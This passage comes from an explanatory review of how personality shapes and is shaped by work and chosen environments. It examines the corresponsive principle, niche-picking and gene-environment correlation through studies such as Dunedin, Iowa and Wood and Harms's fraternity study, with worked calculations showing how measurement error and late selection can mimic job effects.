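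Evidence about older people's choices bears more directly on niche-picking. In *Genetic associations with educational fields*, Cheesman, Anapaz and colleagues (2025) studied the educational specialisations of 463,134 people in Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, using official education registers rather than self-reports. Common genetic variants accounted for an average of 7% of the variation in who entered each of ten broad fields, from 3% for health and welfare to 14% for natural sciences and mathematics. The average fell to 4% when the researchers held years of education constant.

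They also found genetic correlations between these choices and personality. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic variants are associated with two characteristics. Choosing social fields such as teaching and health care over technical ones had a genetic correlation of 0.42 with extraversion and 0.37 with agreeableness. These correlations would be expected if outgoing people like Maya seek work with people, but they can't show that the trait came first.

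In a separate Dutch sample, eight of the ten polygenic scores predicted who had studied the matching field, but the best explained only about half a percent of the variation. Cheesman and colleagues then held the parents' scores constant for 17,705 people. The estimates stayed about the same size, but only those for arts and humanities and for engineering remained statistically significant. The sample was too small to show whether passive links matter for the other fields.

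People also sort themselves by place. In *Genetic effects on migration behavior contribute to increasing spatial differentiation*, Kuznetsov, Metspalu and colleagues (2025) analysed DNA from 183,576 adults in Estonia, 41% of whom no longer lived in their county of birth. Migration had reduced old regional differences in ancestry but widened regional differences in polygenic scores for education. County of residence explained 1.16% of the variation in these scores, compared with 0.45% for county of birth.

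The main reason was that people with higher scores were moving to Tallinn and Tartu, the two largest cities. The movers also had higher scores, on average, than their siblings who lived elsewhere, so differences between families can't fully explain the pattern. Among siblings born in the same county, where they now lived explained only about 0.14% of the variation in scores. This comparison probably misses some of the effect, because siblings who all moved to the same region contribute nothing to it. The scores also concern education, so the study shows that genes can affect where people live, but not that personality is the reason.

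Each design deals with passive links differently and misses something else.

| Design | Passive links | What it misses or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Twins who grew up together | Mostly count as shared environment, not as heritability | Misses genetic influence on surroundings that both twins share |
| DNA of unrelated people | Mix with active and evocative links | Misses rare variants and genes that act in combination |
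| Adoption | Absent, unless agencies match children to similar families | Needs many adopted children, who are increasingly hard to study |
| Polygenic scores within families | Absent | Uses weak scores and needs very large samples |

Within-family studies also usually assume that one sibling's genes don't affect another's life, as *Indirect genetic effects of siblings* (2026) notes. If one sister's love of drawing discouraged the other from going to art school, comparing them would exaggerate the effect of each sister's own genes.

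### Active choice or other people's response

None of the four designs separates active choice from evocation. In the Norwegian families, some children may have kept asking their mothers what the letters were, and some mothers may have taught a child more because they noticed that she learned quickly. Either would produce the same association between the child's score and the mother's teaching. Both probably happen in most families, since a mother is likely to keep teaching a child who responds eagerly.

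Students' own choices and other people's decisions both affect field of study. Students apply for courses they like, but teachers encourage some of them and not others, universities reject some applicants, and some students drop out. Cheesman and colleagues count active and evocative links together as direct genetic effects. They suggest that some people may leave a field because it doesn't suit them and others because of discrimination. Similarly, the Estonians who moved to Tallinn may have wanted city life, or a university or employer there may have selected them.

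Selection and evocation are easier to tell apart when people have little choice over their environment. Hardly anyone chooses to be bullied, so if genes are associated with being bullied, the more likely explanation is evocation, in which people's traits draw reactions from others. Lella, Antonucci and Pergola (2023) argue in *The interpretation of discrepancies between peer victimization experiences reported by different informants* that classmates' reports may capture these reactions more objectively than victims' own reports.

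For jobs, researchers could separate people's own choices from employers' choices by recording who applied for a vacancy that everyone knew about and which applicants got an offer.

### Why chosen environments count towards heritability

Heritability includes every route from genes to a trait, even those that run through the environment, such as when a society mistreats children who have red hair. Kendler and Baker call these environmental routes "outside the skin" pathways, and they call routes within the body, such as an effect on brain chemistry, "inside the skin" pathways.

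Parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins because of the twins' genes, so this difference in treatment, which critics sometimes raise as an objection to twin studies, isn't always a flaw in the method. In a hypothetical example from *Heritability*, genes make some children strong-willed, their parents respond by being stricter, and the children become depressed decades later. Identical twins are more often equally strong-willed, so their parents treat them more similarly, and that treatment is part of how the genes affect depression.

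Such a route can contribute little. In the earlier examples, genes for extraversion correlated at 0.19 with having a sociable job, and the job had an effect of 0.08 on later extraversion. Multiplying these shows that the route through the job adds about 0.015 to the correlation between genes and extraversion. Without it, that correlation would fall from about 0.63 to 0.62, and heritability from 40% to about 38%. Many experiences with effects in the same direction could together account for far more.

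Austerberry and colleagues measured the whole path from children's genes, through their mothers' teaching, to the children's school results. A child's polygenic score had an association of 0.13 with how well the child later did at school, and the mother's help with letters and words accounted for about 0.01 of that. Mothers reported both the teaching and the school results, so even this small figure may partly reflect how they saw their children.

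However, a heritable environment doesn't necessarily affect people. Plomin mentions research on genetic influence on how much television children watch, but finding such influence wouldn't show that television changes them. In the study of 3,000 children, genes appeared to explain nearly all of the 0.30 correlation between parents' socio-economic status and children's intelligence, although the margin of error was wide. Other heritable environments do seem to matter. In a twin study Plomin cites, genes had some influence on how chaotic children's homes were, but the effect of the chaos on later disruptive behaviour was environmental. So even a precise estimate of the heritability of sales jobs wouldn't show whether Maya's job made her more outgoing.

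## What the corresponsive principle claims

If Maya's job did change her, it might have made her more outgoing, more patient or more cynical. The corresponsive principle is a claim about which change is most likely. In *Work Experiences and Personality Development in Young Adulthood*, Roberts, Caspi and Moffitt (2003) proposed that life experience tends mostly to "deepen the characteristics that lead people to those experiences in the first place". For example, if people get high-status work partly because they are socially dominant, then high-status work should change their dominance more than their other traits.

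The corresponsive principle connects two views of personality and work. Many researchers had studied how jobs change people, but much of their work overlooked how personality affects which jobs people get. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa's five-factor theory, by contrast, allows traits to affect careers but not careers to affect traits. It attributes all trait change to biological maturation, as Oeltjen and Kandler (2026) explain in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*.

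### Deepening or maintaining

Later authors have restated the principle with different meanings. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2015), in *Genetics of Personality Development*, write that experience typically magnifies the traits that led to it. *Principles of Personality Continuity and Change*, a textbook extract from W. W. Norton, states that traits "remain consistent or even magnify". Donnellan's textbook chapter *Personality Stability and Change* mainly uses the principle to explain why people stay the same. For example, ambitious, confident people get demanding jobs, which call for ambition and confidence.

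The claim that traits "remain consistent or even magnify" is hard to prove wrong because it holds whether experiences strengthen traits or only maintain them.

Beam and Sharp (2024), in *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, treat the two readings as rivals. They reserve "corresponsive principle" for the idea that people and environments intensify traits, and call the maintenance version the "niche-picking principle", although niche-picking usually means the act of choosing environments. They studied neuroticism, extraversion and openness in Swedish twins aged 36 to 91. Twins from the same family, whether identical or fraternal, generally stayed about as different or became more alike. This fits maintenance better than amplification, at least from middle age onwards. The study can't show whether the twins had grown apart in their teens and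 twenties, when most people are still finding their niches.

A trait can "deepen" without anyone's score going up. Roberts and colleagues compared people with others who had started at the same level, while the average was also changing. Their New Zealand participants generally became less prone to distress between 18 and 26, but those who struggled to pay for food and bills improved less than the rest, so their proneness to distress deepened only relative to other people's.

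### Selection, socialization and correspondence

The principle adds a third claim, correspondence, to the selection and socialization effects. Correspondence means that an experience most changes the trait that led people into it, and pushes that trait further in the same direction.

Correspondence can fail even when the other two claims hold. The invented figures below show some possible effects of a sales job, in standard deviations. In every row, extraversion correlates at 0.30 with getting the job and conscientiousness doesn't correlate with it at all.

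| Effect on extraversion | Effect on conscientiousness | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | Correspondence |
| 0 | 0.08 | The job changes a trait that didn't help anyone get it |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | The job changes both traits equally, so extraversion isn't special |
| −0.08 | 0 | The job weakens the trait that led people into it |
| 0 | 0 | Selection without socialization |

Two negative effects can also correspond. Suppose anxious people are less likely to get well-paid work, and well-paid work makes people less anxious. Anxiety then keeps people out of jobs that would have reduced it, so the difference in anxiety between anxious and calm people stays larger than it otherwise would.

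*Personality and peer groups in adolescence* uses the term "corresponsive specificity" for the idea that the trait that leads people to choose an environment should change most. Its example is impulsive teenagers, who choose impulsive friends and then encourage one another's impulsivity. If the principle is right, these friendships should affect impulsivity more than traits that played no part in the choice of friends. A study that measures only impulsivity can't test this because it can't compare the change in impulsivity with changes in other traits.

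Measurement error can produce a false corresponsive pattern. In the earlier example, noise in the score at 17 made a job with no effect seem to raise extraversion by about 0.05. With the same reliability and stability, a trait that correlates with the job at only 0.10 would seem to rise by about 0.015, and a trait unrelated to the job wouldn't seem to change at all. The traits most strongly correlated with the job would therefore seem to change most, and in the direction the principle predicts, even if jobs never changed anyone. A convincing test has to correct for this error or find effects too large for it to explain.

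Roberts and colleagues describe correspondence as the most probable kind of personality change, so a single exception doesn't refute the principle. W. W. Norton describes principles of this sort as general claims that can guide research, not exactly empirical facts or theoretical statements. But if exceptions were as common as cases that fit, the principle would be a poor guide for research.

### Other principles of development

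In 2008, Roberts, Caspi and the psychologist Dustin Wood listed the corresponsive principle among seven principles of personality development. Three of the others are easy to confuse with it, partly because several principles can apply to the same person.

The cumulative continuity principle is that people's rank order on a trait becomes more stable as they get older. Suppose extraversion scores in Maya's year group correlate at 0.5 between the ages of 17 and 27 and at 0.7 between 27 and 37, purely because the biological changes of growing up have finished. None of the other principles applies, because the average score hasn't changed and no experience has changed anyone.

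The maturity principle is that people, on average, become more dominant, agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable from adolescence onwards. If everyone in a year group gained six points of conscientiousness by age 27, whatever they did for a living, that would fit the maturity principle but would not be evidence of niche-picking or the corresponsive principle.

According to the social investment principle, committing to roles such as spouse, parent or boss changes people's personalities as they try to meet the expectations that come with those roles. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* applies this to new managers, who may act in a more open or extraverted way because people expect it of managers. Suppose Tom is careless, becomes a father by accident at 22, commits himself to the role and becomes more conscientious. This is social investment but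 not correspondence, because his carelessness, if anything, led him into an experience that reduced it. The change in Tom also hardly affects the average for his year group.

Maya's case could fit the corresponsive principle alone. Suppose she feels no commitment to selling phones but becomes more outgoing because chatting earns her money. Ines takes a job in an archive because she likes quiet, and becomes more reserved. Their changes cancel out, so average extraversion stays the same. If such changes are as common at 40 as at 20, they also give no reason to expect rank order to become more stable with age.

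These processes may overlap. If most people start work and have children at about the same age, commitment to these roles could help explain why average conscientiousness rises. The evidence is stronger for some of the principles than for others. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which applies them to people's values, counts four as empirically well documented, and the corresponsive principle isn't among them. The four are cumulative continuity, maturity, social investment and plasticity (the principle that surroundings can change people at any age).

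### How surroundings might strengthen a trait

Roberts and colleagues explain correspondence mainly through reward. An experience that suits someone feels validating, and the person develops the rewarded trait further. When an experience doesn't suit them, as when a shy person has to work in telemarketing, they feel alienated and try to leave.

Leaving matters because it limits how long an unsuitable job can change someone's personality. Suppose each year of selling phones adds one point to anyone's extraversion score, but outgoing staff stay for five years on average and reserved staff for one. The outgoing staff gain an average of five points and the reserved staff gain one, so people who were already outgoing change more, even though each year in the job has the same effect on everyone.

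People may also leave because they have changed. *Personality and peer groups in adolescence* raises the possibility that a teenager whose personality changes will gradually lose old friends. If so, researchers who looked only at lasting friendships would underestimate how much people change.

Reward explains maintenance more easily than amplification. Commission gives Maya a reason to keep chatting, but if she chats no more than she would have anyway, there is no obvious reason for her to become more outgoing. The job has to get her to chat more than she otherwise would, though one that demanded far more might drive her away. The stronger version of the principle therefore seems most plausible for experiences that suit people but also stretch them.

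Reward also doesn't explain why unpleasant traits would deepen, since people don't find consequences such as unpaid bills validating. Roberts and colleagues suggest that alienated and hostile adolescents get caught in a vicious cycle, in which their personalities lead them into work that goes badly. Donnellan's chapter describes a smaller cycle of this kind, which starts when a stranger bumps into someone and spills their coffee. An aggressive person is more likely to take it as an attack and respond rudely. The stranger may well be rude in return, which rewards neither of them but confirms the aggressive person's view of other people.

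A change in a trait also has to last, and Oeltjen and Kandler describe how this could happen. A new role brings expectations and feedback, and people adjust how they act, think and feel at the time. If they do so often enough, the adjustments may become habits, spread to other situations and lead to a lasting change in the trait. Maya might at first greet customers because her manager tells her to, later do it without thinking, and eventually start conversations at bus stops too.

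The process could easily stop before the new behavior spreads to other situations. Someone who works in a shop can be talkative there for years and remain quiet everywhere else. Her answers to a questionnaire about how she behaves "in general" might then barely change, even though her colleagues would say the job had transformed her. Oeltjen and Kandler consider the whole process plausible in theory, but they describe the existing evidence that life events change traits as inconclusive.

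### Power in fraternities and sororities

Power is a useful test of correspondence because the traits that help people gain it may differ from the traits it strengthens. For example, a group might give influence to considerate people, who then become bossy. Roberts and colleagues had expected dominant people to get high-status work and to become more dominant because of it.

Wood and Harms (2017), in *Evidence of Non-Corresponsive Causal Relationships Between Personality Traits and Social Power*, studied 364 members of seven fraternities and sororities (men's and women's student social clubs) at the University of Illinois. A year later, 297 still belonged to their clubs, and 181 of those completed the follow-up.

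Members rated each other's influence on a scale from 1 to 7. A typical participant received 33 ratings in the first year and 42 in the second, so the averages were very reliable, at about 0.95. Because measurement error was small, the correlation of 0.58 between influence in the two years means that some members had really gained influence and others had lost it.

The participants also rated how well 59 adjectives described them, first in general and then as members of their club. Two or three other members usually described each participant too. Research assistants had separately judged how far each adjective reflected pursuing one's own goals ("agentic") and being oriented towards other people ("communal"). "Assertive" and "energetic" were among the most agentic adjectives, and "kind" and "cooperative" among the most communal. Wood and Harms scored each person by how closely their description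 matched these judgements.

The results below are partial correlations that control for the person's club, their length of membership, and the starting level of whatever is changing.

| | Communal traits | Agentic traits |
|---|---|---|
| Trait predicts a gain in power | At least 0.19 in all three kinds of description | 0.18 in other members' descriptions only, falling to 0.03 with communal traits held constant |
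| Power predicts a rise in the trait | No significant link | 0.17 in self-descriptions as a club member, but only with the starting levels of both traits held constant |

Communal people therefore tended to gain influence, but gaining it didn't seem to make people more communal. Wood and Harms suggest that groups give power to people who seem likely to help the other members get what they want. Having power then frees people to pursue their own goals, because others are less able to punish them for it. If so, power strengthens a different trait from the one that helps people gain it.

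A study at a single point in time could easily have missed this and concluded that assertiveness was the way to gain power, because agentic members had more influence than others at both the start and the end of the year. But assertive people might have won their influence when they first joined, or become more assertive after gaining it.

The evidence that power raises agentic traits is weak. The correlation of 0.17 appeared in only one of the three kinds of description. For single adjectives, members with more influence became more "persuasive", "assertive" and "talkative", but single adjectives are noisy measures. Wood and Harms point out that noise in the starting scores exaggerates this kind of effect.

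The contrast between the two kinds of trait is also less certain than the table might suggest. With 181 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so 0.19 and 0.17 are statistically indistinguishable. People who scored high on agentic traits usually scored high on communal ones too (with correlations of about 0.8), so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Less communal members were slightly more likely to leave their clubs or skip the follow-up, so the final sample wasn't fully typical.

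Timing may explain part of the difference from Roberts and colleagues' workplace findings, because most of the students already knew one another well. Wood and Harms suspect that assertiveness matters more in new groups, where talking first and setting the agenda can be mistaken for competence. They also suspect that researchers who measured people before they joined a group might find more correspondence. A later experiment fits the first part of this explanation. In *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups*, Härtel, Hoch and Back (2024) had people take turns leading brief tasks in online groups. Extraversion mattered more for whom the others saw as a leader, partly because extraverts came across as assertive, while agreeableness and emotional stability mattered more for how effective they thought a leader was.

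### When to expect correspondence

Wood and Harms still think correspondence is a good general expectation, but they argue it depends on the "press" of an environment, meaning which behaviour it encourages or discourages. A trait that helps people into an environment should grow there if the environment also rewards the behaviour that goes with the trait. If it rewards some other behaviour, another trait should change. If it punishes the original behaviour, the original trait should weaken.

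Psychotherapy is a clear case of an environment weakening the trait that led people to it. Neurotic people are more likely to seek therapy, and successful therapy makes them less neurotic. Infectious disease may work similarly, since outgoing people meet more people and so catch more illnesses, while people in places with more disease tend to be less outgoing. Effects like these tend to make people more alike.

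This explanation would be circular if researchers inferred the press from how people changed, because every result would then fit. Wood and Harms propose measuring the press separately, for example by asking people in a role how useful or acceptable it is to be assertive, or by checking whether assertive people are happier and more successful there than elsewhere. They didn't do this in the fraternities and sororities, so their account of why power had these effects is still a hypothesis.

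They expected more correspondence in paid work. An employer can hire people for being outgoing and industrious and then pay bonuses for the same qualities, whereas a fraternity has no comparable way to keep its influential members considerate. But the traits that help people get a job may not always be the ones it rewards, and promotion is one point where the two can differ. Asselmann, Holst and Specht (2023), in *Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader*, used a German survey to compare 2,683 leaders with 33,663 other people. Future leaders were already more extraverted, conscientious and willing to take risks, and they became more extraverted and more willing to take risks as the new post approached. After starting it, they became less extraverted, less conscientious and less willing to take risks.

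One possible reason is that people behave differently while trying to win a promotion and relax once they have it. Another is that leading rewards different behaviour from getting chosen to lead. The survey didn't measure what the leaders' jobs rewarded, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. But it shows that a formal job doesn't guarantee correspondence.

The principle is therefore most likely to hold where the same behaviour helps people get into a situation and is rewarded once they are there. Selling phones on commission meets this condition for Maya, since being friendly helped her get the job and earns her money every day. If she is promoted to run a sales team, as she hopes, it may be because of her charm, but she may then spend her days on rotas, targets and complaints. That job might make her more organised, but there is little reason to expect it to make her more outgoing.

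## Tests of the principle at work

Roberts and colleagues first tested the corresponsive principle on participants in the Dunedin Study, which has followed 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Their result appears to support the principle strongly, and a later study in Iowa found much the same. But both studies have a weakness in their timing, and people's choice of jobs could have produced the same pattern even if no job had changed anyone.

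### The Dunedin study

Roberts and colleagues analysed the 910 participants who described their work at 26 and weren't homemakers. At 18, most were still at school. By 26, 79% were working more than 35 hours a week, and the most common job was sales assistant or representative, held by 86 people.

The participants had filled in a version of the MPQ at 18 and did so again at 26. It gave ten narrow scales, such as aggression and self-control, and four broad ones that combine them, which makes 14. From the interviews at 26, the researchers built seven measures of work:

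- Occupational attainment combined a job's status and complexity with the person's education and pay.
- Resource power was having a say over hiring, firing and pay, and supervising other people.
- Satisfaction was how much people liked their job.
- Involvement was how much it mattered to them.
- Financial security was rarely running out of money for food, medicine or bills.
- Autonomy included setting one's own hours and having no boss.
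- Stimulation was using one's skills, learning new things and giving colleagues advice.

The 14 trait scales and seven work measures form 98 pairs, each with two coefficients. The predictive coefficient is the correlation between the trait at 18 and work at 26. The change coefficient is the association between work at 26 and the trait at 26 among people who had the same trait score at 18. If the principle is right, pairs with a large predictive coefficient should also have a large change coefficient with the same sign.

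| Trait and work measure | Predictive coefficient | Change coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation and occupational attainment | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Alienation and financial security | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| Achievement (liking hard work) and involvement | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Social potency (liking to lead) and resource power | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Aggression and occupational attainment | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Alienation and autonomy | −0.02 | 0.10 |
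| Traditionalism and occupational attainment | 0.08 | −0.06 |

Alienation is the feeling that other people mistreat you, betray you and spread rumours about you. Alienation at 18 had a correlation of −0.32 with attainment at 26, which means that if half of all 26-year-olds had good jobs, about 34 of every 100 who had been more alienated at 18 would have one, compared with 66 of those who had been less alienated. Among people who were equally alienated at 18, those whose attainment was one standard deviation higher were 0.17 standard deviations less alienated at 26. The difference was still 0.16 when the researchers held the other six work measures constant. So alienation kept people out of good jobs, and it also seemed to fade in those who got them and persist in those who didn't.

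The last two rows of the table are exceptions. People with more autonomy at work became slightly more alienated, although alienation at 18 had hardly predicted who would have autonomy.

Roberts and colleagues counted a pair as a match if both coefficients were statistically significant or if neither was. Of the 98 pairs, 81 matched, or 83%. They also found a correlation of 0.87 between the predictive and change coefficients, and no more differences between men and women than chance would produce.

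### The replication in Iowa

Le, Donnellan and Conger (2012), in *Personality Development at Work*, repeated the test with up to 442 people from a long-running study of families in rural Iowa. The participants completed the brief MPQ in 1994, when they were about 18, and again in 2003, when they were nearly 28. They described their work in 2001, about two years before the final trait measure. In the Dunedin study, the work and final trait measures had come from the same round of interviews, so someone who felt gloomy that week might have given gloomy answers on both.

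The Iowa study used only the four broad traits. It compared them with income and five job conditions: how well the job fitted the person's talents, how much say they had, how free it was from tension, its material benefits, and its physical safety and comfort. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the two coefficients had the same sign, and the correlation between the two sets of coefficients was 0.76.

Agentic positive emotionality, the broad trait nearest to extraversion, fits the principle well when the outcome is having a say at work. Teenagers who scored higher on the trait tended to have more say at work later (correlation 0.17), and having a say predicted an increase in the trait (change coefficient 0.22). The same trait was also involved in one of the four exceptions. Ambitious, forceful teenagers went on to have slightly less tense jobs (0.08), but people in less tense jobs became slightly less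 ambitious and forceful (−0.09).

Le and colleagues also had parents rate their children's personalities in 1994. The parents' ratings predicted job conditions about as well as the teenagers' own did, so a tendency to answer questionnaires cheerfully or gloomily can't fully explain why traits predict work. Holding school grades and the family's social position constant made little difference to the results. These checks strengthen the case for selection, but the evidence for socialization still relied on people's own descriptions of both their jobs and their adult personalities.

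### What the matches count

The 83% match rate in the Dunedin study is weaker evidence for the principle than it seems. A count from the published coefficients suggests that in about half of the 81 matches, neither coefficient was significant. These pairs fit the principle, since a trait that has nothing to do with getting a job shouldn't change because of it, but they would also be common if most jobs had nothing to do with most traits. The 98 pairs also aren't independent, because the four broad scales are made from the ten narrow ones.

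In Iowa, eight of the 24 predictive correlations were no larger than 0.04. In a sample of about 400, the sign of a correlation that small is close to random.

The correlations of 0.87 and 0.76 depend partly on the arbitrary direction in which traits are scored. Psychologists could just as well score negative emotionality in reverse and call it calmness, which would flip the signs of its coefficients without changing anything about the people. Neither paper reports the correlations with this reversed scoring, but the published tables contain enough information to calculate them. The Dunedin correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.72, and the Iowa correlation from 0.76 to 0.48.

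The correlations fall when negative emotionality is reverse-scored because much of the original agreement came from a broad tendency for favourable traits to go with favourable jobs, in both the predictive and the change coefficients. When negative emotionality is scored in the usual direction, its coefficients are mostly negative in both sets and those of the other traits are mostly positive, which alone produces a high correlation. The correspondence that remains after reversing the scale is better evidence that particular jobs deepen particular traits. It is fairly strong in the Dunedin data and moderate in the Iowa data.

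### The same pattern without any effect of work

A more serious problem is that people's traits change between 18 and 26, and they choose jobs throughout those years. Suppose Maya and Ravi are equally outgoing at 18. Maya becomes more outgoing at 21, for reasons unrelated to work, and takes a sales job at 24 because it now appeals to her. At 26 she is more outgoing than Ravi and has a more sociable job. Researchers who hold extraversion at 18 constant will attribute her change to the job, even though she changed three years before taking it.

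A short calculation, which isn't from either paper, shows how large this late selection effect could be. It assumes the following:

- Work has no effect on the trait.
- The true correlation between the trait at 18 and the trait at 26 is 0.6.
- People's jobs at 26 reflect the trait as it is at 26, with a true correlation of 0.3.
- The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.76, about the median for the ten narrow scales at 18 in Dunedin.

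The trait at 18 is then related to the job only because it is related to the trait at 26, so their true correlation is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Noise in the questionnaire multiplies a correlation between a trait score and a job by √0.76, or about 0.87, and a correlation between two trait scores by 0.76. The researchers would therefore observe these correlations:

- trait at 18 and job: 0.1569
- trait at 26 and job: 0.2615
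- trait at 18 and trait at 26: 0.456

The change coefficient is (0.2615 − 0.1569 × 0.456) / (1 − 0.1569²), or about 0.19. The researchers would also find a predictive coefficient of about 0.16, and could easily conclude that the job had deepened the trait.

The table compares this result with the results under some other assumptions. In every row, work does not change anyone's personality, and the true correlation between the job and the trait that guided the choice is 0.3.

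| Assumption | Predictive coefficient | Change coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs reflect the trait at 26 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Jobs reflect the trait at 26, and the questionnaire is perfect | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Jobs reflect the trait at 18 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| The trait never changes, so only measurement error is left | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Measurement error does some harm, but late selection does much more, and a perfect questionnaire wouldn't help.

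Late selection, like measurement error, creates a false appearance of correspondence. If the true correlation between trait and job is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the two coefficients shrink to about 0.05 and 0.06. Both are zero if the correlation is zero and negative if it is negative. Across many traits, the two sets of coefficients would therefore correlate almost perfectly, apart from sampling error.

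Roberts and colleagues observed that their predictive and change coefficients were usually about the same size. Late selection would produce that pattern, but so would a real effect of work. They also suspected that measuring traits only twice had made them underestimate the link between work and personality change. The calculation shows that having only two measurements could equally have made them overestimate how much work changes people.

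Late selection alone doesn't seem to explain every pair. For alienation and attainment, the predictive coefficient (−0.32) was nearly twice the change coefficient (−0.17), whereas the calculation makes the change coefficient slightly larger. But selection at both ages could produce these coefficients without attainment having any effect on alienation. For example, feeling mistreated might lead someone to leave school early and then, at 24, to fall out with a manager who could have promoted them. Work may have had an effect in Dunedin, but the study can't distinguish it from late selection.

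### How far the Iowa timing helps

The Iowa participants described their work two years before the final personality questionnaire, so a passing mood can't have affected both. But they described it seven years after the first questionnaire, which left plenty of time for traits to change and then influence people's choice of job.

The assumption that traits change this much is realistic for Iowa. Each of the four traits correlated with itself at 0.47 to 0.57 between 1994 and 2003. After correction for measurement error, the estimated correlations are about 0.55 to 0.70, close to the 0.6 in the calculation. If the trait changes at a steady rate and jobs in 2001 reflect the trait in 2001, the calculation gives a change coefficient of about 0.16 for Iowa, compared with 0.19 for Dunedin, so the better timing removes only a small part of the problem.

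Another personality questionnaire in 2001 would have helped much more. By holding the 2001 score constant, researchers could have compared people who were alike when they described their jobs, rather than seven years earlier. Under the same assumptions, the false change coefficient would fall from 0.16 to about 0.06. The remaining 0.06 would come entirely from measurement error, which statistical models can correct for.

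Le and colleagues also note that they had no measure of people's work in 1994. They think this matters little because work at around 20 has been found to predict work at 30 poorly. Jobs also changed quickly later on, and the fit between people and their jobs in 2001 correlated at only 0.24 with their fit in 2003. It would be a little surprising if something so short-lived had a lasting effect on personality, although fit had change coefficients of 0.11 to 0.16 for three of the four traits.

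### Promotion and openness

*Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* followed Australian employees from 2005 to 2009. Of those who began in lower-skilled jobs, 247 moved up into managerial or professional work and stayed there, while 1,710 did not move up. Each extra point of openness on a seven-point scale raised the likelihood of moving up by 39%. No other Big Five trait predicted moving up.

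To test whether upward job changes affected personality, *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* matched people who moved up with people who hadn't, using their age, sex, education, time in the occupation and all five traits in 2005. As the corresponsive principle predicts, the groups differed significantly only in openness by 2009. Those who had moved up averaged 4.40 and the others 4.18, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations.

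Late selection is less of a concern here than in Dunedin. Openness in 2005 correlated at 0.74 with openness in 2009, about as high as the questionnaire's reliability allows, so people's true rank order can hardly have changed. Measurement error is still a problem, because matching people on a noisy score doesn't fully remove the initial differences between them. Those who were promoted were about 0.4 standard deviations more open to begin with. With a reliability of 0.74, roughly a quarter of that gap, or about 0.1 standard deviations, would remain after matching. Measurement error could therefore explain up to half of the apparent effect of promotion.

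### From childhood to late middle age

*How Our Work Influences Who We Are* (Woods, Edmonds and colleagues, 2020) covered a much longer period. In the 1960s, teachers in Hawaii rated the personalities of their pupils, aged 6 to 12. About 600 of the pupils reported their occupation at around age 50 and rated their own personalities at around 58. The researchers scored each occupation on six standard dimensions, such as how artistic, social or conventional the work is.

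Only openness fit the principle. Open children were slightly more likely to end up in artistic work and in investigative work, such as research (both correlations were 0.12), and people in those jobs were more open at age 58. But the indirect effect of childhood openness on adult openness through the job was only 0.01 to 0.02. Conscientious children differed from others on all six dimensions of their later work, yet none of these differences seemed to affect how conscientious they became.

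Several links had no matching selection effect. People in social jobs were more extraverted and agreeable at 58 (both 0.11) and less neurotic, but none of these traits in childhood had predicted who would get such jobs. Woods and colleagues suggest that many people are in a job for reasons other than their personality, such as needing the money, and adapt to it. Ines would adapt in this way if she took the sales job and gradually became more talkative. Woods and colleagues also describe a 15-year study of graduates by Bart Wille and Filip De Fruyt, who found only one corresponsive effect. Less open people took more conventional work, and their openness then declined faster than usual.

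The exceptions in Hawaii and the matches in Dunedin are both weak evidence about the principle, for the same reason. In Hawaii, forty years passed between the teachers' ratings and the reports of people's jobs. A shy child could have become outgoing by 25 and chosen a social job because of it. The childhood ratings would not show this selection, so the job would seem to have changed a trait that had not influenced the choice of job.

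### Workload and self-esteem

*Transactions between Big-5 personality traits and job characteristics across 20 years* (Holman and Hughes, 2021) uses data on the traits and jobs of 1,049 American participants, collected three times at ten-year intervals. The participants were on average 41 at the start. With three measurements, researchers can look for the whole loop, in which a trait leads to a change in the job and that change later alters the trait.

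Holman and Hughes found no pair of trait and job characteristic that showed both selection, where the trait predicts a change in the job, and socialization, where the job changes the trait. People with heavier workloads became more extraverted, open and agreeable, but no trait predicted whose workload would grow. Conscientious and neurotic people gained more freedom in how they did their work, but that freedom changed none of the traits. Holman and Hughes note that Chia-Huei Wu, in one earlier study, and Angelina Sutin and Paul Costa, in another, had also found little sign that traits and job characteristics influence each other in a loop.

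Even the effect of workload on personality is doubtful. Holman and Hughes used a model that separates each person's steady trend from the influence of earlier workload, and it gave coefficients of 0.39 to 0.64, which aren't on the same scale as the change coefficients above. In a simpler check based on their published correlations, workload predicts these traits ten years later with coefficients between about −0.02 and 0.08, holding the earlier trait score constant. The model also implied that neurotic people gain freedom at work, but in the raw data they reported slightly less of it at every point. Results that depend this heavily on the model need support from other studies, and the three studies linked job demands to different traits. Sutin and Costa linked demanding work only to extraversion, while Wu linked time pressure to conscientiousness and neuroticism but not to any of the three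 traits that Holman and Hughes linked to workload.

The participants' age may also matter. Most people have settled into a line of work by 41, so a study that starts then could miss much of the selection that happens early in a career.

Krauss and Orth (2022) pooled 30 samples with a total of 53,112 people to study self-esteem, which is not a Big Five trait but is similarly lasting. Self-esteem predicted later work experiences with coefficients of 0.05 to 0.10, and work experiences predicted later self-esteem with coefficients of 0.02 to 0.05. This is some of the best evidence that influence runs both ways. But the effects of work are much smaller than the typical change coefficients in Dunedin and Iowa, and are small to medium by the usual benchmarks. Krauss and Orth conclude that their findings support the corresponsive principle. The findings support influence in both directions, but they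 can't support correspondence because testing it requires more than one characteristic.

### Separating people from their changes

Ordinary longitudinal studies mix lasting differences between people with changes within one person. Maya may be more outgoing than Ines throughout her life, and also more outgoing in some years than in others. A lasting difference caused by something unmeasured, such as her aunt's coaching, can then look like an effect of her job.

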